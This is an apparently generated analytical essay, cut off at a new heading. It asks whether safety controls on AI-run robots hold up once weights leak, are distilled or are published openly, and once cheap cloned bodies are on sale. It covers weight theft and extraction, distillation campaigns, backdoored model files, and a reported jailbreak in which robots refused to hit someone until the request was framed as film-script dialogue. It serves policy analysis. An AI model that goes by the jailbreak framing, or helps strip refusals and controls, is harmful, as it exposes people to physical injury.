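# Can safety controls on embodied AI survive cheap hardware clones and leaked weights?

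## What robot safety controls depend on

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid robot, a robot dog, a drone or a self-driving car. Older industrial robots repeat a fixed program, usually behind a fence, whereas an embodied AI system takes an instruction in ordinary language, observes its surroundings through cameras and works out its movements as it goes. That flexibility makes it useful in homes and hospitals, but also makes its mistakes and misuses hard to list in advance. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) divide the physical danger into purposeful and accidental harm, and judge the existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient for the range of risks these systems pose.

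Many safety controls on AI-controlled robots rest on two assumptions. The first is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay with the developer, since anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. The second is that the robot is a certified product, meaning that its maker or an outside body has formally found that the design meets a safety standard. Neither assumption always holds, because some developers publish their weights, others can lose them to theft, and manufacturers sell cheap robots that copy one another's designs. The question is how much protection remains when a person can buy a robot body from one seller, get the model elsewhere and join the two without anyone's approval. The answer may differ between controls, and between preventing accidents and stopping an attacker.

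### The parts of an AI-run robot

The body is the frame, motors, battery and sensors. The motor controller, which sits closest to the motors, is the electronics and software that turn a target such as "bend the elbow to 40 degrees" into electric current, many times a second. It often enforces limits on speed and force.

The policy, the learned model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements, sits above the controller. A common design is the vision-language-action model, which takes images and written instructions and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as a conditional probability. In simplified form, it is π(a | v, s, l; θ), the probability of each action a given the camera images v, the state of the robot's joints s and the instruction l, where θ is the model's weights. The weights contain all of the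 policy's skill and any caution it learned in training.

Larger systems split the work between models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three that Google DeepMind released in July 2026: a reasoning model that plans a task, a main vision-language-action model that moves the robot, and a smaller vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind updated the main vision-language-action model in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The reasoning model can work with other companies' hardware. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) show it fetching snacks with Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, by calling Spot's own navigation and arm commands. Developers access the reasoning model over the internet, and its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists no required hardware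 and forbids use in safety-critical work.

Cloud services can give developers control over how robots are used, as well as supplying computing power. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that many robot models are too large to run entirely on the machine. A developer who hosts a model can refuse requests or close an account. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* says that much of language-model developers' current ability to prevent harmful use comes from hosting. It also expects slow or dropped connections to push computation onto the robot, where that protection weakens.

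The last part is the operator, the person or firm that gives the instructions, looks after the machine and decides where it works.

### Five places to put a control

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Every copy of the weights keeps this training, but it can fail even when no one has altered the model. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that robots refused a plain order to hit someone, but that the refusals broke down when the researchers presented their requests as dialogue for a film script. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

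A manufacturer can build safety controls into the certified product, such as a force limit, an emergency stop or a zone around people that the arms cannot enter. Barez favours this approach because it works even when the model is wrong. Model developers depend on it too. The technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) says its policies need to be connected to safety-critical lower-level controllers, depending on the hardware and the setting. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. The same page describes a feature that stops work when a person comes close, but warns that the feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The company has not tested its models on every make of robot, so safety depends partly on hardware that it neither builds nor chooses.

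Factory software is a third place to put safety controls. A maker can ship a speed cap or a geofence, which stops a machine from entering a mapped area. These limits are cheap to add and easy to update, and they last as long as the owner keeps the maker's software.

A registry links a machine to a responsible person. It doesn't block the machine's movements, but it makes people easier to trace, which may make them more careful. Governments can also act at the border and the point of sale by seizing shipments, banning a brand or withholding an approval that a product needs before it can be imported. These controls apply regardless of which model the robot will later run, but they don't affect machines already in the country or stop people from downloading models.

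Safety controls are easier to apply before robots are delivered than afterwards. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot-safety laboratory, note that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require physical visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this quicker, but it would also give hackers a new way in and threaten privacy.

### Why a test covers only the robot tested

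Thorough testing on one robot does not alone show that an altered copy of the policy is safe, or that the same policy is safe in another body. Even identical weights can produce different movements on different robots. Policies commonly output scaled numbers, which software on the robot converts into distances or angles. An output of 0.5 might mean 5 centimetres on a robot whose scale runs to 10 centimetres, and 15 centimetres on one whose scale runs to 30. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) therefore treats the weights and conversion rules as a single unit when judging safety. Its experiments replayed recorded movements instead of running a live policy, so they show how the same outputs can produce different movements, but not how often this causes accidents.

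Physical differences between robots add to the problem. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and the slope a machine can climb as properties that designers must not carry over from one robot to another. A robot moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 38 centimetres, while a copy with brakes half as strong needs 75 centimetres. If both follow a rule to brake when a person is half a metre away, the copy will not stop in time.

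Skills transfer between robot bodies much more easily. Parada reports that the on-robot model adapts to a new two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. *Nautilus* (2026) describes launching a policy file prepared for simulation on a real robot arm, changing only the hardware-specific software and not the file itself. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that successful transfer of a capability does not establish that the safety evidence has transferred too. It recommends assessing the policy, sensor processing, action interface, monitor and backup controller together.

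Some safeguards can work on more than one robot body. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision safeguard with a formal probabilistic guarantee and demonstrates it on two robot bodies and three policies, in simulation and on hardware. This suggests that not every new robot needs a wholly new safety method. But somebody still has to install the safeguard and set it up correctly, and the seller of a cheap copy may have no reason to.

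### Who defeats a control

A buyer can defeat a safety control without knowing it exists, for example by skipping the registration on a second-hand robot dog and never installing an update. Clear instructions help, but a control that is on by default helps more because the buyer doesn't have to do anything.

A seller may defeat a control to save money by leaving out a sensor, fitting a weaker brake or skipping a test. The customer usually cannot tell. Inspections, liability and blocked shipments can deter the seller, but a campaign to educate users would not.

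A person who wants to do harm knows about the control and tries to get around it. Fines and instructions do little to stop someone planning a serious crime, so the control has to make the act harder, more expensive or easier to detect.

Officials divided drone threats in a similar way some years ago. Werner, in *Drones the need for countertechnology*, quotes Michael O'Shea of the US Department of Justice, who sorted them into "careless, clueless or criminal". The Home Office's *UK Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Strategy* (2019) likewise separates ignorance and recklessness from deliberate crime. Both classifications concern the people flying the drone. With cheap robots, the seller matters too, because a robot that lacks a brake can injure a customer who follows every instruction.

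DroneLife (2019), a trade publication, objected to the American phrase, arguing that it exaggerates the danger and invites heavy regulation, and that people who already ignore altitude limits and registration will ignore more complicated rules too. The second argument is sound for duties placed on users but weaker against duties placed on manufacturers, because a pilot who has never read the rules still benefits from a factory-installed limit. The lines between types of user are also blurred, and Sinha and colleagues describe misuse as a spectrum from idly testing what a robot will agree to do to deliberately weaponizing it.

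### Measuring reach

Reach is the share of machines in use on which a control is present and working. It is the product of three shares:

reach = c × p × k

Here c is the share of machines whose makers or sellers the rule binds, p is the share of those machines that shipped with the control working, and k is the share of the correctly shipped machines on which it still works in use. Because p and k are each measured only among machines that passed the previous step, multiplying the three shares is exact even if they are not independent.

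In an invented example of 1,000 robots, c = 0.8, p = 0.9 and k = 0.7. The rule binds the makers or sellers of 800 robots, 720 of those leave the factory with a working control, and 504 still have one in use. Reach is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. The other 496 robots lack the protection because the rule never covered 200 of them, 80 shipped without the control and 216 lost it later. Raising k from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts reach to 0.576, while raising p from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.56. The weakest step therefore usually deserves attention first, if the costs are similar.

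The formula leaves out makers who fit a control voluntarily, as the Home Office says some drone manufacturers did with geofencing, so it underestimates the control's reach where that is common. Sellers who omit the control lower p, while uninformed owners and people who remove the control mostly lower k. Leaked weights can lower c if the control binds only the original developer, because it doesn't bind the new holders.

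Reach also doesn't measure how well a control works where it is present. The US federal rule on air-pollution reporting, as reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, calls for separate percentages for a control's reduction efficiency, effectiveness and penetration. If a working control prevents half of the accidents a robot would otherwise cause, and those accidents are spread evenly across robots, a reach of 0.504 cuts total accidents by about 25 percent. The real benefit would be smaller if the unprotected robots also had the worst brakes, which seems likely when the same seller economizes on both controls and brakes. Still, each additional protected robot prevents some injuries, so average reach matters for accidents.

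A person planning harm needs only one suitable robot without a working control. If that person could inspect five robots drawn at random from a large population with reach of 0.504, the chance of finding at least one without a working control would be 1 − 0.504⁵, or about 97 percent. With reach of 0.95, the chance would still be 23 percent for five robots and 64 percent for twenty. The person could also use product descriptions and online forums to identify an uncovered model in an afternoon. Protection therefore depends on how much money, skill and risk of discovery are involved in the easiest way to get a suitable machine without the control, including removing the control from a protected one. Higher reach may not change these requirements at all.

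It is more effective against unplanned violence, because someone acting in anger will probably use whatever robot is at hand. A widely used identity system could also make an unidentified machine stand out, if anyone is able to check.

### Drones and counterfeit electronics as comparisons

Drones have a long record of control, which general-purpose robots are too new to have. According to the Home Office, by 2019 a quadcopter that could fly reliably outdoors cost less than £100 and took minutes to learn, whereas a model helicopter twenty years earlier had cost hundreds of pounds and taken considerable skill to fly. Governments and manufacturers responded with registration, identification signals, geofences and restrictions on sale. Those measures make it possible to examine c, p and k in a market of cheap, modifiable machines.

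Counterfeit electronics are closer to the case of the seller who cuts costs. They falsely carry another maker's brand or a certification mark, so they show whether inspectors can keep out unsafe goods whose paperwork looks correct. The comparison is weaker for clones, which copy another maker's design or function but are sold under their own name. Brand owners have a reason to report counterfeits and can often help identify them, but a clone may carry no false label.

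Most differences between drones and ground robots make drones easier to control. Drones fly in public airspace, where authorities can draw a boundary around an airport and a receiver on the ground may pick up a signal, while a household robot works out of public view. China's DJI has long dominated the consumer drone market, so a change to its factory software could reach a large share of machines. In a market with many robot makers, a change by one company would reach a smaller share. Drones also arrived under a long-established regulator. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority could sort them by weight, which tracks capability fairly well in the air. Weight is a poor guide to the danger of a robot that pours boiling water, since, in Barez's example, the same tilt of a kettle can fill a mug or scald a child. Useful household work also requires touching things, which drone pilots mostly try to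 avoid.

Poor results from registration and geofencing on drones would therefore be a bad sign for ground robots, while good results would be only mildly encouraging. Hosted models are an exception, because if a robot needs a developer's server to plan a task, the developer can refuse, which the maker of an ordinary hand-flown drone never could. This control lasts only as long as no adequate copy of the model runs on the robot itself.

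## How robot control models get copied

A person can obtain a robot control model without its developer's oversight by stealing the weights or receiving them from an insider, extracting them from a robot, training an imitation on the model's behaviour, or downloading weights that a developer has published. Downloading published weights is lawful and requires little more than an internet connection, which limits what a developer can achieve by blocking the other routes.

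### Theft and insider leaks

A thief can get an exact copy of a model's weights by gaining access to where the developer stores them, through hacking, bribery or a job at the company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two further requirements for using stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. For a robot policy, the thief also needs the rules that convert its outputs into movements on a particular body.

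In the best-known leak, in March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models for anyone to download, about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. Within days hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta could not recall the copies, and that July it released the next version, Llama 2, openly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models, close to GPT-4 in performance, had leaked. Its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral's case is the closer parallel for robots because the model leaked from a customer rather than the developer.

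The main incidents reported in 2026 involved access to models, accounts and code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights. In July the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) treats that break-in as a sign of what a government could do.

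Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models to help run its hacking. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days extracting the product's architecture, parts list, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not list model weights among the stolen material, but a rival with this material could build a similar system much faster. Know-how is also harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

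### What weight security promises

RAND's 2024 report is still the usual standard for judging how well model weights are protected against theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. The report also defines five security levels, each matched to a more capable kind of attacker than the last.

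| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off local devices, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
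| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels describe likely outcomes, not guarantees. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking level 3 is enough against every attacker to thinking no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged level 5 unattainable in 2024. Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since an attacker can steal a spare copy from a poorly guarded machine however well the other copies are protected.

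Leading laboratories appear to be around level 3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the finding as "at or just below" level 3 and attributes it to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, they can keep out most criminals but not a determined government.

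Their stated aims are higher. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, notes that the policy now covers insider threats and includes level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. Practice can lag behind these aims. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

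These ratings concern companies that mainly build language models. A start-up that trains robot policies has less money for security, and its weights are easier to steal because they are smaller. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and conspicuous. A policy with 3.3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6.6 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about nine minutes, while a two-terabyte model would take 44 hours. Copying the small model may not exceed a limit on outgoing data that protects the large one, so a robotics company would have to set its limits much lower or depend on other measures.

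### Extraction from a robot that carries its weights

Developers have good reasons to run a policy on the robot itself. A walking or grasping machine has to correct its movements many times a second, and using a distant server adds delay. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres before it responds to what its cameras saw. Some policies reduce the effect of this delay by sending a short batch of movements at once, but the later movements are then based on old images. Farms, mines and ships may have no reliable connection, and some customers don't want video of their homes or factories to leave the building.

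Developers often compromise by keeping the large planning model on a server and putting a smaller policy on the robot, as Google DeepMind does with its on-robot vision-language-action model. The customer then physically possesses the weights that produce the robot's movements, even if they never see the file. The developer still controls the planner, but a customer who needs only the physical skills may be able to replace the planner with another language model.

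To extract the weights, the copier needs a robot, technical skill and time. Buying the robot removes most of the obstacles that a thief faces at a data centre. There are no guards or network monitoring, and the copier can ruin several machines while learning how to open one. If every robot of that model carries the same weights, one successful extraction is enough to supply everyone else. The copier gets the policy as the maker shipped it, usually with the conversion rules for that robot's body.

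RAND's scheme is poorly suited to model weights that customers hold. Its level 2 benchmark already suggests keeping weights on servers and off local devices, and its level 3 benchmark calls for central storage with few points of access. RAND counts "on-premises deployment", where another organization runs the model on its own premises, among the environments that need protection. But that organization is normally a partner with its own reasons to guard the model, while a robot buyer may be the attacker.

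Makers can encrypt the stored weights, use chips that tie the weights to one device, forbid copying by contract, or ship only a weaker model on the robot. The robot must decrypt the weights to use them, so encryption protects them only as well as the hardware hides them while the robot is running. Shipping a weaker model is more dependable, because nobody can extract a skill the model lacks, but it makes the product worse.

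Someone who receives a copy second-hand also takes a risk. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security of robots run by large AI models, describes how a model file with a hidden backdoor can lead to unsafe physical behaviour. The user of an unofficial copy doesn't know who has handled it and has no developer to ask whether it matches the original.

### Distillation

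Distillation copies a model's behavior without access to its weights. The copier collects examples of what the model did in given situations and trains a new model to do the same. For a robot policy, each example pairs the camera images v, joint positions s and instruction l with the action a that the original model produced. Training then adjusts the new model's weights φ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log π(a | v, s, l; φ). The copier needs a starting model, computing power and enough examples.

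A model trained on recordings of another robot model only approximates the original, and its small errors can build up. Suppose the copy errs in a fraction ε of the situations in its training recordings. One error can put the arm in a position the original never reached, where the copy has no example to follow and is likely to err again. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of errors can therefore grow with εT² in the worst case, instead of εT, so a task ten times as long could produce a hundred times as many errors. A copier who can still query the original can collect its responses to those unfamiliar positions and add them to the training data, which brings growth back towards εT under suitable conditions. Access to the live model is therefore more useful to a copier than recordings alone, and cutting it off does some good even after the copier has collected plenty of data.

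Language models show how large such campaigns can become. An early and harmless example was Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600 in March 2023 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

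The campaigns then grew. In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It had earlier told US senators of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Because the two counts differ so much, both are better treated as estimates. Bans slowed the work only briefly, because when Anthropic closed one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

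In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six firms and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek used American models to train R1, whose weights it published in January 2025. When a firm publishes the weights of a distilled model, a capability from a paid service can become free to download. The evidence doesn't establish how much of the models' ability came from distillation, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

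The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they learn. Altering answers is far more dangerous when the model controls a robot, because a slightly wrong arm movement could injure someone, whereas slightly worse text may annoy a wrongly suspected customer.

Robot owners can also collect data without fake accounts by recording their own machines. A robot that chooses ten actions a second produces 288,000 examples in an eight-hour day. Many are nearly identical, and recordings of a robot that only stacks boxes don't show how to pour tea, so copying a general policy would take many robots doing varied work. Copying one narrow skill should be much easier. Google DeepMind's on-robot model adapts to a new body from few examples, so someone who starts from a capable open model may not need a huge dataset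 either.

### Lawful open release

Users of an open-weight policy download its complete weights, often with the developer's own code for retraining. To run it, they need a robot, a computer and some skill in connecting them. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has published its π0 and π0.5 policies this way. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published its GR00T models for humanoids, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, has also published its own. Chinese releases include Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Ant Group's LingBot-VLA, a model of about 4 billion parameters published in January 2026.

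| Policy | Weights published | Parameters | Size at two bytes each | Licence | Computer needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 7 billion | 14 GB | MIT for code, Llama 2 terms for weights | Graphics card with about 15 GB of memory |
| π0 and π0.5 | February and September 2025 | About 3.3 billion | 6.6 GB | Apache 2.0, with Google's Gemma terms for the underlying model | Graphics card with more than 8 GB |
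| GR00T N1 to N1.6 | 2025 | 2 to 3 billion | 4 to 6 GB | NVIDIA's own | One graphics card or an NVIDIA robot computer |
| SmolVLA | June 2025 | 450 million | 0.9 GB | Apache 2.0 | Consumer graphics card, or an ordinary processor at lower speed |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | February 2026 | 4.7 billion | 9.4 GB | Apache 2.0 | Consumer graphics card |

Developers replace these models every few months, so the table shows a minimum, and newer versions may be considerably better. Older versions remain useful to a copier because a new release doesn't delete existing downloads.

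None of these policies needs a data centre. Retraining a policy takes more memory than running it, but a high-end gaming card has enough for a light retraining of π0, which takes a little over 22.5 gigabytes according to Physical Intelligence's instructions. Retraining all of its weights takes more than 70 gigabytes, and a user can rent a GPU with that much memory by the hour. The physical work is harder. The user has to collect demonstrations on the robot, calibrate its cameras and repair what breaks.

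The licence is the only barrier to misuse, and it lets the developer sue people who break it but doesn't prevent them from downloading the model. Governments could forbid publication, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. An American ban could reduce future releases by American companies and make foreign models harder for law-abiding firms to use, but it would not bind Chinese publishers or remove the copies that people already have.

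### How far open policies trail closed ones

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, estimates that Chinese general AI models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, although many leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. The estimate shouldn't be applied to robots, because progress there depends on demonstrations that someone has to record on real machines.

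Robotics lacks a common test that could settle how Gemini Robotics 2.5 compares with open policies. Developers usually report success rates on their own tasks, with their own robots and objects. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, several open policies already succeed more than 95% of the time, so a better policy could score only slightly higher. A fair comparison would use the same robot, the same tasks and the same number of practice examples for every model.

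The closest thing to such a comparison is in Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on the first Gemini Robotics. Its researchers rebuilt π0 and trained it on Google's own data, because that version did better than the weights Physical Intelligence had published. Gemini Robotics beat the rebuilt model, most clearly on unfamiliar objects and instructions. The test is old and Google ran it on its own model, but it suggests that part of the closed models' advantage comes from training data. Stealing the weights would give a copier that part of the advantage, which the architecture alone would not.

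### Whether securing weights protects the public

RAND accepts that once a developer has published a model, securing copies of it has no value. The same reasoning applies when somebody else has published a model that is just as good. Securing a model protects the public only from what it can do that published models cannot. If a published control model can already steer a robot dog through a building and have it drop a package, securing a better one does not prevent that act.

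Anthropic and OpenAI would answer that some of the danger lies in that difference. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic is most concerned about authoritarian states, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military to use in drones. A free hobbyist control policy would not give such a military what it wants, but stolen frontier weights might, so the case for security is much stronger when the threat is a government than when it is a person with a robot arm in a garage.

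The other reply is that a temporary lead gives defenders time to act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders of computer systems can use advanced AI before attackers have equally good tools. Software makers can do a lot in a few months because they can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to millions of computers.

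Defenders can do less with a lead over copiers when the model controls robots. A developer could use the time to learn what a new policy makes possible, warn hospitals or airports, and update robots that accept updates, but a better brake or a separate force limiter can go only into machines not yet built. Suppose that the number of robots in use doubles every year, that few are scrapped, and that the lead lasts seven months. By the end of the lead, about a third of the robots in use would have been sold during it, so a safeguard fitted to every new robot from the first day would still be missing from the other two-thirds. In practice, fewer than a third would have the safeguard, because designing and testing hardware takes months. With an 18-month lead, robots sold during the lead would make up about 65% of those in use.

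Theft can end the lead at any point. If a rival steals the weights in the first week, defenders have only that week to prepare, and they may not know it because copying a file leaves the original in place. Harjas argues that laboratories should not count on racing ahead to gain time for safety work later, because a foreign government can steal their lead. The plan is weaker still for robot policies, because developers who put their newest weights on robots they sell give every buyer a chance to copy them. Developers could preserve more of the lead by keeping the newest skills on a server for the first months and putting them on robots only after defenders have had time to prepare, but the robots would be slower and would stop working whenever they lost their connection.

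## Cheap, copied and rebranded robot bodies

Someone who has copied or downloaded a policy still needs a robot to run it on. They can buy a finished one, build one from published plans, or end up with a rebrand, the same machine sold under a different company's name. These options differ in price, included software and who is legally responsible for the robot.

### Prices and shipments

The Chinese company Unitree sells its R1, a humanoid 1.23 metres tall, from $4,900. Its basic G1, a slightly larger humanoid popular with researchers, costs $13,500. The Go2 robot dog starts at $1,600, according to its product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*. A buyer can't tell from these prices whether the robot has any safety certification.

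| Robot (basic version) | Price before tax and shipping | Weight | Maximum load | Battery life | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 robot dog | $1,600 | 15 kg | About 7 kg | 1 to 2 hours | None |
| R1 humanoid | $4,900 | 27 kg | About 2 kg (arm) | 1 hour | None |
| G1 humanoid | $13,500 | 35 kg | About 2 kg (arm) | 2 hours | None |

Rivals charge similar prices. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives starting prices of 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) for Noetix's Bumi and 29,900 yuan (about $4,400) for Booster's K1. Some of the cheapest "humanoids" don't walk. Unitree's two-armed version of the R1 starts at about $3,930 and has a fixed or wheeled base instead of legs, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026).

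Prices have fallen quickly. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that Unitree's Laikago robot dog cost $45,000 in 2018, so the basic Go2 costs about 96% less. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, though part of that drop probably reflects a shift to smaller models. In June 2026 the company cut the R1's starting price in China from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan and began offering immediate delivery (Xinhua, *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026).

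There are still few humanoid robots in the world. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites another firm's count of just over 13,000 for all of 2025. These figures are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 for the first half of 2026, but also a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Robot dogs are more common. Unitree sold 33,294 of them from 2023 to 2025, compared with 5,632 humanoids, according to the share prospectus cited in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

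A few companies make most humanoids. AgiBot and Unitree together held about 74% of the market in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, so a rule that bound only those two would have covered about three-quarters of new humanoids. In the third quarter their combined share was about 55%, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), mainly because UBTech had grown to nearly 20%. To cover the same share, the rule would have had to bind UBTech too. AgiBot and UBTech sell mostly to businesses through partners, so a private buyer is more likely to get a Unitree.

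### What a body is made of

A robot joint combines a motor, the electronics that drive it, a gearbox and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that joints make up 50 to 70% of a humanoid's parts cost, and the share can be higher in simple designs. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists part prices for an 80-centimetre humanoid that people can build themselves. The parts cost $4,312 in the United States and $3,236 in China.

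| Part | US cost | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| 22 joints | $3,512 | Drone motors from online shops, gearboxes from a 3D printer |
| Two grippers | $72 | Easy to make, but much less capable than hands |
| Computer | $129 | An ordinary small PC |
| Motion sensor | $13 | The same grade as in a mobile phone |
| Battery | $70 | Widely available |
| Frame, wiring and the rest | $516 | General suppliers and a 3D printer |

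Most of these parts are commodities because other industries already buy them in large numbers. Finished robots use some of them too. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* found standard battery cells inside the Go2, though Unitree doesn't sell spare legs and motors directly. The Berkeley list doesn't include a camera, and its small PC only has to run a walking policy. Running a vision-language-action model would require adding cameras and either a stronger computer, often one of Nvidia's, or a link to a nearby PC.

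Gearboxes are the main exception. Many robot makers use strain-wave gearboxes, which contain a thin metal ring that flexes as it turns. They are compact and precise, and often multiply a motor's force a hundredfold. Making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment. Knuhtsen and colleagues name Harmonic Drive and Leaderdrive as suppliers. Leaderdrive's gearboxes can cost a third as much as Harmonic Drive's, but many in the industry still consider them less reliable, even after Leaderdrive's more than 20 years of work.

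Unitree avoids this bottleneck with planetary gearboxes, whose gears many factories can cut on ordinary machines. These gearboxes usually multiply force less than twentyfold, so the motor has to produce more turning force. That force is roughly proportional to the motor's current, and the motor's heat rises with the square of the current. With the same motor, lifting the same weight at a gear ratio of 10:1 instead of 100:1 would take ten times the current and produce a hundred times the heat. Unitree fits larger motors to compensate, but its robots still overheat under heavy loads. Restricting strain-wave gearboxes would therefore hold back strong, precise robots more than cheap ones.

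Cutting off Unitree's supply of other parts wouldn't do much either, because the company makes more than 90% of its core components itself, including motors, gearboxes and laser sensors. The wider industry depends more on China than on any one supplier. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most American robotics start-ups, and Tesla for its humanoid, already work with Chinese supply chains. From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for robot joints.

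### Building a robot at home

Several research groups have published complete plans for larger robots. *Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid about a metre tall that costs around $6,800 to build. It uses off-the-shelf joints, DJI drone batteries and an Nvidia computer, and needs no custom circuit boards or precision-machined parts. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a robot of similar height that costs $6,380. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a much smaller one that costs $6,000, 90% of which goes on computers and motors.

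Buying a robot is now usually cheaper than building one. The R1 costs less than the Arcadian robot, arrives assembled and can already walk. The same change happened with drones. Before 2013, a hobbyist could spend $1,200 on parts and dozens of hours on assembly, but then DJI released a ready-made drone for $679. The remaining reasons to build a robot are to learn, to alter the hardware or to get around limits on buying one. Shen and colleagues justify their design partly by citing import restrictions on American laboratories.

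A home-built robot also has no factory software, so the builder decides which safety features to include. The Arcadian design has a wireless switch that cuts power to the motors, but a builder can leave it out.

Building one takes skill, but Chi and colleagues say that most parts arrive within a week and that assembly takes about three days. Getting the robot to work well is harder. The Arcadian robot has no hands yet, and in tests it relied on cameras around the room to measure its height and speed. Its designers say that its walking "is not yet perfect".

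### Who is responsible for a copy

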